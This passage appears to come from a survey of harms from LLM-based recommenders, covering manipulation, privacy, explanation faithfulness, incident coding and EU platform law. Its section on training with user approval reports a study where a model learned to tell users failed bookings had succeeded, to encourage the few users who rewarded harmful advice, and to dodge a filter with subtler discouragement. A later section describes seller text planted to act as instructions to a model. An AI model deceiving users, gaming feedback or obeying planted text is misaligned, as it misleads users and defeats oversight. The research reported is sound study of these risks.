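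Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of user tampering is more precise than the 2024 book's, which describes a system interfering with its own reward or feedback. In the simulation, a click earns the same reward throughout, but the person clicking changes. Protecting the software that counts clicks would therefore not prevent user tampering. One possible remedy is to reward the system according to a fixed model of what the user liked at the start. But if Ana became interested in politics for her own reasons, that system would keep showing her books about ships.

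The simulated recommender generated no text, so language isn't necessary for manipulation. A ranker that plans ahead may be able to change people just by choosing what they see.

### Training on users' approval

An LLM has more ways to earn a reward dishonestly than a ranking system does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the problem. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of going.

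In another task, users told the model they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when these few made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A company that tested the model on a small random sample of users could easily miss this.

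Safeguards worked only in part. The researchers used a second LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for instance by mentioning bad weather. That is harder to detect, because a remark about the weather may be reasonable. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

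These users were LLMs too, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments can't show how many real people would do the same, or whether a current commercial model would learn the same habits. The training also covered only one or two messages at a time, because attempts to train on longer conversations were unstable. The model therefore mostly learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had, rather than to change users gradually as Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender did.

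The result suggests another way to read the small average effect of personalisation. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that almost everyone moved by about that much, or that 2 per cent of people moved by 21.5 points and nobody else moved at all (0.02 × 21.5 = 0.43). Hackenburg and colleagues' average doesn't show whether the second happened. Personalisation may matter more for finding the few people a bad argument will persuade than for making arguments stronger.

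### Outsiders who influence the system

Sellers have long tried to influence conventional recommenders with fake ratings and clicks. With an LLM, they can also plant text meant for the model rather than for customers in the product descriptions, reviews and web pages it may read before making a recommendation. Because the model receives both the operator's instructions and the seller's description as text, it may treat part of the description as an instruction. One planted passage might be enough, whereas fake ratings usually require many accounts.

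This can also influence users. If a publisher's text leads the bookshop's model to rate a memoir as the best choice for every reader, the chatbot may repeat the publisher's praise to Ana as its own advice. She would reasonably take it for the shop's opinion, even though nobody at the shop had decided to promote the book.

An operator can reduce the risk by keeping sellers' text separate from its own instructions and giving more weight to information that sellers can't edit. It can also compare rankings with and without a suspicious passage. If the memoir drops from first place to fortieth when the shop removes one paragraph from the book's description, a person should review that paragraph.

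## What happens to privacy, transparency and shared experience?

A generative recommender can work out more about its users than a conventional one, explain any choice in fluent prose whether or not the explanation is true, and write something different for each person. These abilities affect three areas of the 2020 list: privacy, opacity and social effects.

### What the system learns about people

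In their 2024 book, Deldjoo and colleagues consider the privacy risks in the personal data a recommender takes in, what it infers from that data, and what it outputs. They expect generative models to increase all three risks, especially the risk from what the system infers.

A system can collect different information once people can talk to it. Maya's video app records only which clips she watches. If it adds a chatbot, she might type that she hasn't slept since the baby came and can't take anything strong because she's alone with the baby at night. That one message would reveal more about her health and household than months of viewing. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that LLMs' human-like manner and ability to persuade make people more likely to disclose things they hadn't intended to.

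Maya's app needed thousands of similar users to make its guess about her sister. An LLM may need only a few sentences from one person, because it can draw on associations from its pretraining. *Beyond PII* describes research in which LLMs inferred location, age, income and sex from text, and personal attributes from images too. Older software could do some of this, but LLMs do it more accurately and on a larger scale. They can also infer attributes the writer never mentions, such as the writer's city from a complaint about a particular tram line.

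People sometimes remove sensitive details before they send a message, but this is tedious and they miss things. Browser extensions can help by highlighting possible disclosures, such as an address. To catch a less obvious clue, such as a mention of a tram, a tool would have to predict what another model could deduce from it.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that these leaks can also accumulate over repeated conversations, which increases the risk. The same inferences make personalisation useful, so the harder question is which ones people will accept. Maya may be glad that the app remembers the baby but appalled that it has inferred she is depressed.

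Measuring what a model can infer about people is difficult because researchers rarely know the true attributes of the people in real chat records. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) instead uses synthetic conversations by invented users, whose profiles the researchers can compare with a model's guesses. Counting the personal details in a chat is a poor way to estimate exposure, because two conversations can disclose a similar range of information but carry different risks if the kinds of information differ. One drawback of using invented users is that they may fit familiar patterns more closely than real people do, which would make their attributes easier to guess.

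A generative app can state its conclusion about Maya in its output: "Something gentle, since the nights have been so hard since the birth." A colleague who glances at her home screen no longer has to work anything out, and may believe the sentence even if the app has guessed wrong.

### Profiles that people can read

A conventional recommender often stores a user's profile as a list of numbers that she can't interpret. An LLM can instead keep the profile in ordinary language, such as "New mother, sleeps badly, likes rain sounds, probably short of money." Maya can read this, correct the part about money, and add an instruction such as "don't include my age in my profile", an example from Deldjoo and colleagues. In 2020, Milano and colleagues worried that users would have to predict what a system might infer from their history. A readable profile is an improvement because it shows them what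 the system has inferred.

Anyone who breaks in can also read the profile. A thief who steals a list of numbers still needs a way to interpret it, but the sentence about Maya is ready to use. Deldjoo and colleagues warn that readable profiles may attract attacks for this reason, and that they may also bias the recommendations. Given the words "new mother", the model could draw on everything it has learned about new mothers, and Maya might see only clips about nappies.

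Deleting a line also leaves in place the messages it was inferred from, so the app can infer it again unless it stops using those messages. And Maya's edits matter only if the recommender uses the profile. An app could display the written profile but still choose clips from the old list of numbers. Maya can test this crudely by deleting "likes rain sounds" and checking whether clips with rain sounds stop appearing.

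### Does the explanation describe the cause?

The same doubt applies to explanations. In 2020 the complaint was that recommenders gave few or no reasons. An LLM can write a persuasive explanation for any recommendation, even one chosen at random.

Suppose the bookshop recommends *Lord Jim* to Ana because Ben, whose ratings resemble hers, gave it five stars. An LLM then tells her that she'll enjoy its moral dilemmas. The book does have moral dilemmas, and Ana will probably enjoy them, but the shop recommended it because of Ben's rating. The LLM's explanation is therefore unfaithful by the standard of *FIRE* (2025), which calls an explanation faithful if it is "grounded in the model's actual decision logic".

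*Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes explanations that are true but irrelevant, because they mention real features of an item that the user doesn't care about. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that a faithful explanation can also accompany a bad recommendation, since it accurately describes the model's reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. Ana would benefit from that kind of explanation because she could spot the mistake.

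It seems that people don't prefer faithful explanations. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, used a film recommender that finds its way from a user to a film through a network of facts, such as a shared genre. The path it takes is a record of how it reached the recommendation. An LLM wrote explanations from different information, and 216 people rated them from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness. These are three of the five versions:

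| What the LLM received, besides the film's title | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The recommender's path | 3.12 |
| Films the user had watched | 3.49 |
| A note that the user was a casual viewer, and an instruction to aim for transparency | 3.63 |

Only the first version could describe the cause, though the second could mention films the user had seen. In the third, the LLM had no information about the user's tastes or the recommender's path, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. People liked the third version best. Two other LLMs also invented histories.

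The participants were judging recommendations meant for somebody else, and Ana would be quicker to notice a reference to a book she had never read. Length probably affected the ratings too, since the explanations based on the path were usually a single sentence of about 28 words, and longer explanations generally got higher ratings. Even so, the result supports the earlier worry about testing explanations only for satisfaction. Of the six statements they rated, participants agreed most strongly that the explanation would help them tell when recommendations were wrong.

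*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) gives similar grounds for caution. It compared explanations from six systems with users' own reviews of the same products. The explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but the reviews supported only 4 to 33 per cent of their individual statements. An unsupported statement isn't necessarily false, because the average review yielded only about five statements and the customer may not have mentioned the feature in question. The systems were also old, and the newest used Llama 2. Still, the gap between the two measures is a good reason not to judge explanations by how similar they sound to a real review.

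### Causes that don't fit in a sentence

A company that wants to give the real cause of a recommendation may find it awkward to state. Maya's counterfactual explanation was short because removing two clips about melatonin from her history was enough to change the recommendation.

In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tried seven ways of finding which films had to be removed for a user's top recommendation to drop out of the top five. The average was between 10 and 21 films, depending on the method. Removing one or two was enough in at most 7 per cent of the successful cases. The methods gave different results for the same recommender, so most of them can't have been finding the smallest possible set, and the true numbers may be lower.

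Since nobody wants to read a list of 15 films, Cahlik and colleagues had LLMs summarise each list in a line, and scored the summaries on two measures:

correctness = share of the causal films that the summary fits

informativeness = correctness − share of the user's other films that it fits

One summary read "comedy and drama films from 1990s". It fitted 53 per cent of the films that had caused the recommendation and 45 per cent of the films that hadn't, so its informativeness was only 0.08. It described the user's general taste but explained almost nothing about this recommendation. Average correctness ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, and informativeness from 0.07 to 0.22.

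The LLMs were small and were given only genres and release years, not titles, so better summaries are surely possible. But some of the difficulty may come from the recommender itself, because fifteen films can together produce a recommendation without sharing anything a person would recognise as a reason for it.

### When the model makes the choice itself

If an LLM both chooses an item and explains the choice, researchers can test whether the explanation is faithful by changing the options and comparing what affects the choice with what appears in the explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applied this idea to question answering and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful.

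Results from shopping are more encouraging. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of products while the researchers varied prices, customer ratings and promotional labels. The factors the models mentioned in their written reasoning roughly matched those that affected their choices. Cherep and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, partly because they relied on another LLM to read the reasoning. Reasoning that matches choices on average can also be wrong about individual purchases. For example, ratings might decide 60 purchases in 100 and the reasoning might mention ratings for a different 60.

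Customers may not see that reasoning anyway. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had swayed a model's answer to a test question. In 55.4 per cent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, propose having the model write its reason before it names the item, whereas most systems add the reason afterwards. This order allows the reason to influence the choice but doesn't guarantee that it will. An operator could check by inserting mistakes into the model's reasoning or cutting it short, a technique that *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. If Ana's bookshop changes "she likes the sea" to "she likes weddings" and the model still recommends *Lord Jim*, the stated reason probably had little influence on the choice.

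### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

People often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, but the terms describe different problems. Someone in a filter bubble seldom comes across other views. Members of an echo chamber, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines it, may hear other views quite often but dismiss them, because their group has actively excluded and discredited outside voices.

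The difference affects which remedy might work. Suppose Maya has seen only clips that blame her insomnia on a vaccine. A clip by a sleep doctor might change her mind. Her neighbour Tom belongs to a group whose members have told him for years that doctors are paid to lie, so the same clip may only confirm his distrust. Deldjoo and colleagues warn that adding variety to the feed could entrench views like Tom's.

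The evidence for both filter bubbles and echo chambers is disputed. Eli Pariser proposed the idea of the filter bubble in 2011, and theoretical work has since confirmed that recommendation algorithms can create the kind of feedback loops he feared. It is less clear whether this happens to many real users, and Deldjoo and colleagues treat the question as open. For echo chambers, they cite Mønsted and Lehmann, who found evidence that Twitter's recommender drove the growth of polarised factions around vaccine scepticism.

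These effects are hard to study partly because every method has a serious weakness. Researchers who use records of what people do on a platform can't easily separate the recommender's influence from people's own choice of company. Tom, for example, might have found his group without any help. An experiment could give some users a different recommender, but users influence one another, so its effects would spread to the comparison group. It would also need the platform's cooperation. Simulations avoid both problems, but researchers have to assume how people react, which is often the point in dispute.

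Inconsistent definitions add to the confusion. Pappalardo and colleagues measure filter bubbles in individuals and echo chambers in whole systems. They define an echo chamber as an environment that reinforces opinions or choices within a group. A forum of jazz enthusiasts might qualify under that definition but not under Nguyen's, which requires that outsiders be discredited.

Generated content could make either problem worse. Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that it could supply an echo chamber with new arguments or fabricated evidence. This is plausible, but the studies above concern systems that select what other people have written rather than generate new content.

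### Harm that nobody else sees

If a newspaper prints a dangerous dose of a sedative, thousands of people read it, and one of them is probably a pharmacist who will complain. Maya's app can give her the same advice without any pharmacist seeing it, because it writes the advice for her alone.

Milano and Prunkl call an environment epistemically fragmented when people deal with a system one at a time and have no shared knowledge of what it is doing. Deldjoo and colleagues give two examples. A person may see misinformation that nobody in their community has challenged, because nobody else received it. An algorithm may also infer something about a customer and steer them towards expensive options, so that they pay more than others.

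Conventional feeds already do this to some extent, since no two people's feeds are the same. But the items in them are public, so other people can watch a clip, argue about it in the comments and report it. Nobody else sees a clip made for one viewer, and a remark in a private conversation leaves even less for others to find.

A more varied feed wouldn't solve this. The app could keep everyone out of a filter bubble by showing them a wide range of opinions, and still leave no two users with anything in common to compare. Somebody has to collect what many users received and look for patterns. This is laborious with conversations because most differences between them are harmless, and it requires access to the kind of message Maya would want to keep private.

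Deldjoo and colleagues question whether the usual comparisons between groups still make sense when each person's experience is unique. Such comparisons still work for some harms. For example, an auditor can compare the average price of the hotels that an app offers to men and to women, even if no two customers got the same list. But an average won't reveal a harm that occurs in a single message, such as the one about the sedative.

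### Too different or too alike?

Hyper-personalisation reduces shared experience further. If Maya watches 50 clips a night and the app increases the number it makes for her from 10 to 40, the number she watches from the shared catalogue falls from 40 to 10. She has less time for what her neighbours are watching, even though the app hasn't hidden any of it. Deldjoo and colleagues worry that people like her will lose a balanced picture of what is available.

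The opposite worry is that a few models will make everyone's choices alike. Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, used the Gini coefficient to compare how unevenly different systems spread their recommendations. The coefficient is 0 if a system recommends every item equally often and approaches 1 if it concentrates on very few. GPT-4 scored 0.73 and a conventional collaborative filter scored 0.58. This is one small study of a model that is now old, but the result fits the concern that LLMs favour what was already popular in their training text.

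Cherep and colleagues' shopping experiment provides similar evidence. A higher customer rating made 14 of the 17 models 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Among 30 people who saw the same pairs of products, the effect was 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. If many shoppers let such models choose for them, a slightly better rating could lead most of them to buy the same product.

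Personalisation changed the models' choices but did not make them much more individual. When told that the user was on a tight budget, the models chose mainly on price and largely ignored other considerations. Two shoppers on tight budgets would therefore tend to get the same kettle, however different they were in other respects.

So the two worries are compatible. A million viewers can each get a clip with its own subject and tone of voice, all generated by one model from the same information, with the same gaps. If that model is wrong about the safe dose of a sedative, the error can reach all of them in different words, and none of them will know that the others got it too.

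### Building common ground

The same abilities could also bring people together. A readable profile gives Maya a way out of a filter bubble, because she can add "show me good arguments from people who disagree with me" to it. This depends on the user wanting such arguments, and Tom is unlikely to ask for them.

To counter echo chambers, Deldjoo and colleagues suggest messages that help build common ground, an approach Jonathan Stray has called bridging. Tom distrusts doctors, so hearing from another doctor won't help. He might listen to a message that began with his daughter's health, which he and the doctors both care about. An LLM can write such a message for each reader, which would be far too much work for a public health office.

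Evidence from related research is mixed. Conversations with LLMs change political opinions, but tailoring them to the person has added little on average. LLMs that ranked posts without detailed instructions ranked polarised ones higher. An operator that wanted bridging would have to instruct the model explicitly, then check some months later whether people on the two sides trusted each other more.

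It would also have to infer what Tom believes and write a message designed to change his mind, and nobody else would see that message. This is uncomfortably close to what a manipulator would do. The operator could reduce the resemblance by telling Tom that it had adapted the message for him and letting him read the versions it sent to everyone else.

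## Do recorded incidents fit the categories?

Most recorded incidents fit somewhere in the existing lists of harms, but this supports the lists less than it seems to, because researchers use the same heading for different things and put similar events under different headings. The records also contain many cases of impersonation and very few of manipulation by a chatbot, partly because people are much more likely to notice and report a faked voice.

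### Coding 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) studied 499 publicly reported incidents in which a generative model was at fault, taken from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. It left out the OECD's collection because that collection is compiled automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

Two of the researchers coded the incidents, which means that they assigned each one to categories under written rules. They practised together on a random tenth, coded the rest separately, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. They used three linked lists:

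- **People affected:** up to two of seven kinds of stakeholder. Individual users, organisations that use the system, and developers interact with it on purpose. Other individuals, other organisations, communities and society at large do not.
- **Failures:** as many as applied of 14, from poor training data to malicious use.
- **Harms:** up to two of 41, in 12 categories.

In a talk on *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth work through the case of Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They record two failures, hallucination by the model and improper use by Crabill. The harms are to reputation and civil rights, and the people affected are Crabill and his client. Recording both failures keeps more of the information needed to prevent similar cases than the MIT repository's causal taxonomy, which would list only one cause.

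The harm totals add up to 802, because an incident could have two:

| Category of harm | Count | Most common harm in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdened ecosystems (26) |
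| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks (11), exclusion (11) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution (1), energy use (1) |

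Li and colleagues reworded several harms but had to add only one that earlier lists lacked, "overburdening ecosystems". Their example is magazines that closed their online submission pages because machine-written stories had overwhelmed the editors.

However, a good fit was likely from the start. The researchers' initial categories combined Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 list with a taxonomy built from the AIAAIC Repository, which also supplied many of the incidents. The researchers could also change the categories as they worked.

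### Three meanings of "autonomy"

Autonomy is the largest category, with 178 harms, but only one of them comes close to what autonomy meant in Milano and colleagues' 2020 list, which was concerned with systems that steer their users. Of the 178, 108 were impersonation, 69 were losses of copyright or of rights over one's likeness, and one was a loss of agency. Adding the nearest matches from other categories (four cases of coercion or manipulation, one of addiction and one of over-reliance) brings the count to 7 of the 802 harms. The 2020 concern is therefore among the rarest harms on record, though the category totals alone could suggest that it is the most common.

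*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, uses "autonomy" in another sense. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The study codes this as a harm to autonomy because the student lost their liberty.

Studies can also put similar events in different categories. Li and colleagues put sexualised deepfakes under psychological harm. In Almendralejo, Spain, students made fake nude pictures of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues put this case under representation and dignity, reasoning that the harm lies in how the pictures present the girls to other people. Either choice is defensible, but readers can't compare the two studies' totals for psychological harm.

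### People who never used the system

Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system. They don't give an overall percentage, but in two of the largest categories, all but one of the autonomy harms fell on other individuals or organisations, and all but one of the political and economic harms fell on society. Only reputational harms tended to affect those who used or developed the system.

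This supports Milano and colleagues' complaint that research on recommenders had considered almost only the person receiving the recommendation. An evaluator who asked only whether users were satisfied would miss most of these harms. But the bystanders in the incident data are mostly people whose faces, voices or work somebody has copied. Milano and colleagues were thinking of groups such as providers, who rarely appear in such records. If a chatbot never mentions a hotel, there is no event to report, and the owner may not know about the omission.

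Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analyzed 639 AI incidents and found the opposite. The user was usually the one harmed, and most harms weren't malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative models and other AI. This is plausible, since impersonation harms someone other than the user. The methods may also explain some of the contrast, because Velázquez and colleagues used LLMs to classify the incidents.

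In Li and colleagues' data, malicious use was the most common failure for images, audio and video, while hallucination was common for text and was the failure most often linked to harm to users. A generative recommender that mainly writes text, such as a shopping assistant, may therefore harm its own users more often than the overall result suggests.

### Why the counts are not rates

A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by the number of uses. An incident database supplies neither number, because it contains only the harms that became public:

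recorded incidents = number of harms × share that somebody reports and the database accepts

Suppose criminals fake 1,000 voices in a year and the press reports 100 of the cases, while chatbots persuade 100,000 shoppers to make purchases they regret and the press reports 10. In the database, faked voices will look ten times as common as regretted purchases, although they are actually a hundredth as common.

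Real reporting is probably uneven in a similar way. Li and colleagues expect databases to contain too many sensational cases, such as deepfakes, and too few problems that companies find during development and have no duty to publish. People also hide unauthorised use of AI at school or work. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to include harm that builds up over months. This helps explain why the data include only one lost job and two environmental harms.

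The results also depend on which incidents are included. Jiao and colleagues took most of their cases from the OECD collection and included incidents involving recommender systems, such as TikTok promoting suicide content to vulnerable teenagers. They found 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use, while Li and colleagues found one. Jiao and colleagues still warn that slow and private harms remain under-reported.

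Aviation has the same problem. NASA states that reports to its voluntary safety incident system can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues, however, that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

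That argument needs some care with Li and colleagues' figures, because their totals include some harms that may never have happened. When a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. Nobody could tell whether this was the wrong decision, but the researchers coded it as if it was.

### Do coders agree?

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) made agreement between coders part of the design of their taxonomy, presented in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. More than 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, drew on earlier taxonomies and over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository. Their taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

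Between February and April 2024, members of the group tested the categories in nine rounds, making more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. They compared their answers and revised the definitions where they had diverged. To measure agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. If two coders disagree on 20 incidents in 100, and chance alone would produce 50 disagreements, alpha is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6, even though they agree on 80 per cent of incidents. By convention, researchers want a value above 0.80 for firm conclusions and draw only tentative ones from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

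Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't yet tested the taxonomy on anyone outside their group. People who spend months rewriting definitions together learn what their colleagues mean, so their scores can improve even if the wording is no clearer to a stranger.

Li and colleagues give no agreement score when describing their method, so readers can't tell how often the two coders differed before they talked. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on a random sample of 150 of their incidents. Alpha was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failures. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, was 0.58 for the judgement that an incident was only a possible worst case. Coders had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use, a distinction that often depends on intent.

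Coders can reach higher agreement with a long list of categories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies the MIT repository's 24 subdomains to 1,901 incidents and reports a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 between two coders for the type of risk. Agreement on who had deployed the system was lower and less stable, at 0.66 to 0.84. High agreement doesn't show that the coding is accurate, because two coders who always chose the harm named in the headline would agree almost perfectly while missing the same harms.

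### The case against general lists

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* that evaluations built on existing taxonomies can reveal only a limited amount about how a system will affect people in a particular setting. Better definitions wouldn't answer this objection.

One reason is that harm depends on context. The hour that kept Maya from sleeping might be welcome to someone working a night shift. An evaluator can't tell the two cases apart by looking up "manipulation" in a list, or by testing the model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

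Some harms can't be put on one scale. If a model works badly in an Indigenous language, the usual remedy is to collect more text in that language. Yet some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their language data and passing on their knowledge than about access to the technology. A table with one row for unequal performance and another for control of data doesn't show how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Berman and colleagues think the communities should lead such decisions.

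Berman and colleagues argue that whoever writes the list influences which harms evaluators look for, and that a developer who works through it weighs losses that other people will bear. They would therefore put governance first and have affected groups take part in monitoring and decisions once a system is in use.

The incident data partly support the argument about context. Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 of their 1,331 incidents (59 per cent) to the way people and organisations had deployed or governed a system, and only 196 (15 per cent) to the model's technical behaviour. These figures are tentative because agreement on failures was modest, and the researchers needed a list of failures to produce the figures. The argument about context seems stronger against using a taxonomy to predict what a system will do than against using one to record what it did.

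### Finding what nobody has tested

The main reply to Berman and colleagues is that a shared list can reveal gaps. If evaluators sort every known test into the same categories, an empty category shows that nobody is testing for that risk. But a category with many tests may still be poorly covered. In Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 review, for example, 60 of the 83 evaluations of representational harm covered only text. Coverage was thinnest for information and safety, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harms.

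Most of the tests in that review covered only capability, and Li and colleagues argue that such tests mostly address harms to users. If so, evaluators had concentrated on the smaller part of recorded harm.

In a newer count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail on each of Solaiman and colleagues' seven base-system categories from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the result properly). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison favours outsiders somewhat, because the researchers searched for outside studies category by category, while a developer got a zero for each category it left out.

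The gaps have different causes. Only 15 of the 186 release reports from developers (8 per cent) mentioned the work of labelling data and moderating content. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because they don't know whom a developer employs or on what terms. Environmental reporting, by contrast, used to be fairly good. Its average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the earlier figure covers only four models. One developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Reporting on bias also declined overall, but less steadily, and it rose in the last quarter studied.

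This information is useful and would be hard to collect without a common list. But the list also limits which gaps a count can reveal. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a system, so their seven categories don't include over-reliance or manipulation. The categories also don't cover harm to businesses that a recommender never shows to anyone. A perfect score in all seven would provide no information about these harms. Berman and colleagues worry about similar omissions.

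### Coding the same event alike

Suppose the travel site tells Daniel, who uses a wheelchair, that a hotel has a step-free entrance. He arrives to find six steps, and a newspaper reports it. One coder might file this under misinformation and another under unequal service for disabled people. To get the same answer from both, a taxonomy needs:

1. **A definition of one incident.** If ten guests relied on the same false description, coders need to know whether to count one event or ten. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) counts an event only once per database, however many articles cover it.
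2. **Separate fields for the failure, the harm and the people affected.** Here these might be a false claim, a lost night's stay and Daniel. Some records lack the last field. *AI Harmonics* (2025) notes that the data from MIT's incident tracker rate the severity of harms without specifying which groups they affect.
3. **Rules for borderline cases.** A rule might reserve "unequal service" for reports showing that the site makes more mistakes for disabled guests than for others. Daniel's case alone wouldn't meet it.
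4. **A limit on the number of codes.** Li and colleagues chose the two most severe harms, while Abercrombie and colleagues let coders list as many as they found. The same event can therefore add different amounts to the totals.
5. **A standard of evidence.** Abercrombie and colleagues count a harm as actual only if a source explicitly states that it happened, and as potential if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. If the newspaper had found the false description before anyone booked, the harm would be potential.
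6. **A way to record that the answer is unclear.** Jiao and colleagues couldn't assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their incidents, and left these out of that count instead of guessing.
7. **A test on people who didn't write the rules.** The results should give agreement for each field separately, since two coders may agree that Daniel lost a night's stay but disagree about whether the model or the hotel's listing was at fault.

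## What happens when platform law is applied to a chatbot?

Researchers who classify an incident differently can discuss it and change their coding, but a legal category determines what a company has to do. Since 31 August 2026, the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The EU passed the DSA in 2022 with services that carry other people's content in mind. OpenAI now has to use a list of risks that lawmakers drew up for feeds, marketplaces and search results to assess a system that writes its own answers.

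The list of risks fits ChatGPT fairly well because it is sorted by outcome, and most outcomes are the same whoever wrote the text. The law's definitions of services fit much worse because they depend on who supplied the content.

### Article 34 and the six areas

When platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly EU users assess their systemic risks, Article 34 requires them to consider how severe and how probable each one is. The risks fall into four groups:

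- (a) the spread of illegal content
- (b) harm to fundamental rights
- (c) harm to public debate, elections and public security
- (d) harm to public health, minors, and people's physical or mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence

Point (b) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) mentions seven rights in particular: dignity, private life, data protection, freedom of expression (including media pluralism), non-discrimination, the rights of the child, and consumer protection.

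Two other articles deal with recommenders directly. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, meaning the factors that most affect what people see. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user, according to a European Parliament summary. If Maya's video app were large enough, it would have to offer her a feed that didn't use a profile built from her viewing.

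| Area in the 2020 list | Nearest match in the DSA |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate content | Illegal content (a); public health and minors (d) |
| Privacy | Private life and data protection (b); Article 38 |
| Autonomy and personal identity | Dignity and consumer protection (b); mental well-being (d) |
| Opacity | Article 27 |
| Fairness | Non-discrimination (b) |
| Social effects | Public debate and elections (c); media pluralism (b) |

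Article 34 of the DSA doesn't list opacity as a risk, and neither does the 2021 list for language models. The DSA instead requires openness, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Article 34 doesn't list autonomy separately either. If an hour of clips keeps Maya from sleeping, that harm fits under well-being, but if the app steered her without making her feel any worse, an auditor would have to argue from dignity or consumer protection. Article 34 covers providers least, since news publishers come under media pluralism but a Lisbon hotel that no system ever recommends has no obvious place on the list.

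### What OpenAI has to do

OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. A year earlier the figure was 41.3 million, just under the threshold for designation, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Since the designation, OpenAI has reported 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September on its help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 17 per cent more than in the six months to March.

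OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess the risks at least once a year, and before adding any function likely to have a critical effect on them. It must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against them. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* also lists annual independent audits and a compliance department separate from the rest of the business. Fines can reach 6 per cent of global annual turnover. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in court, but OpenAI apparently hasn't.

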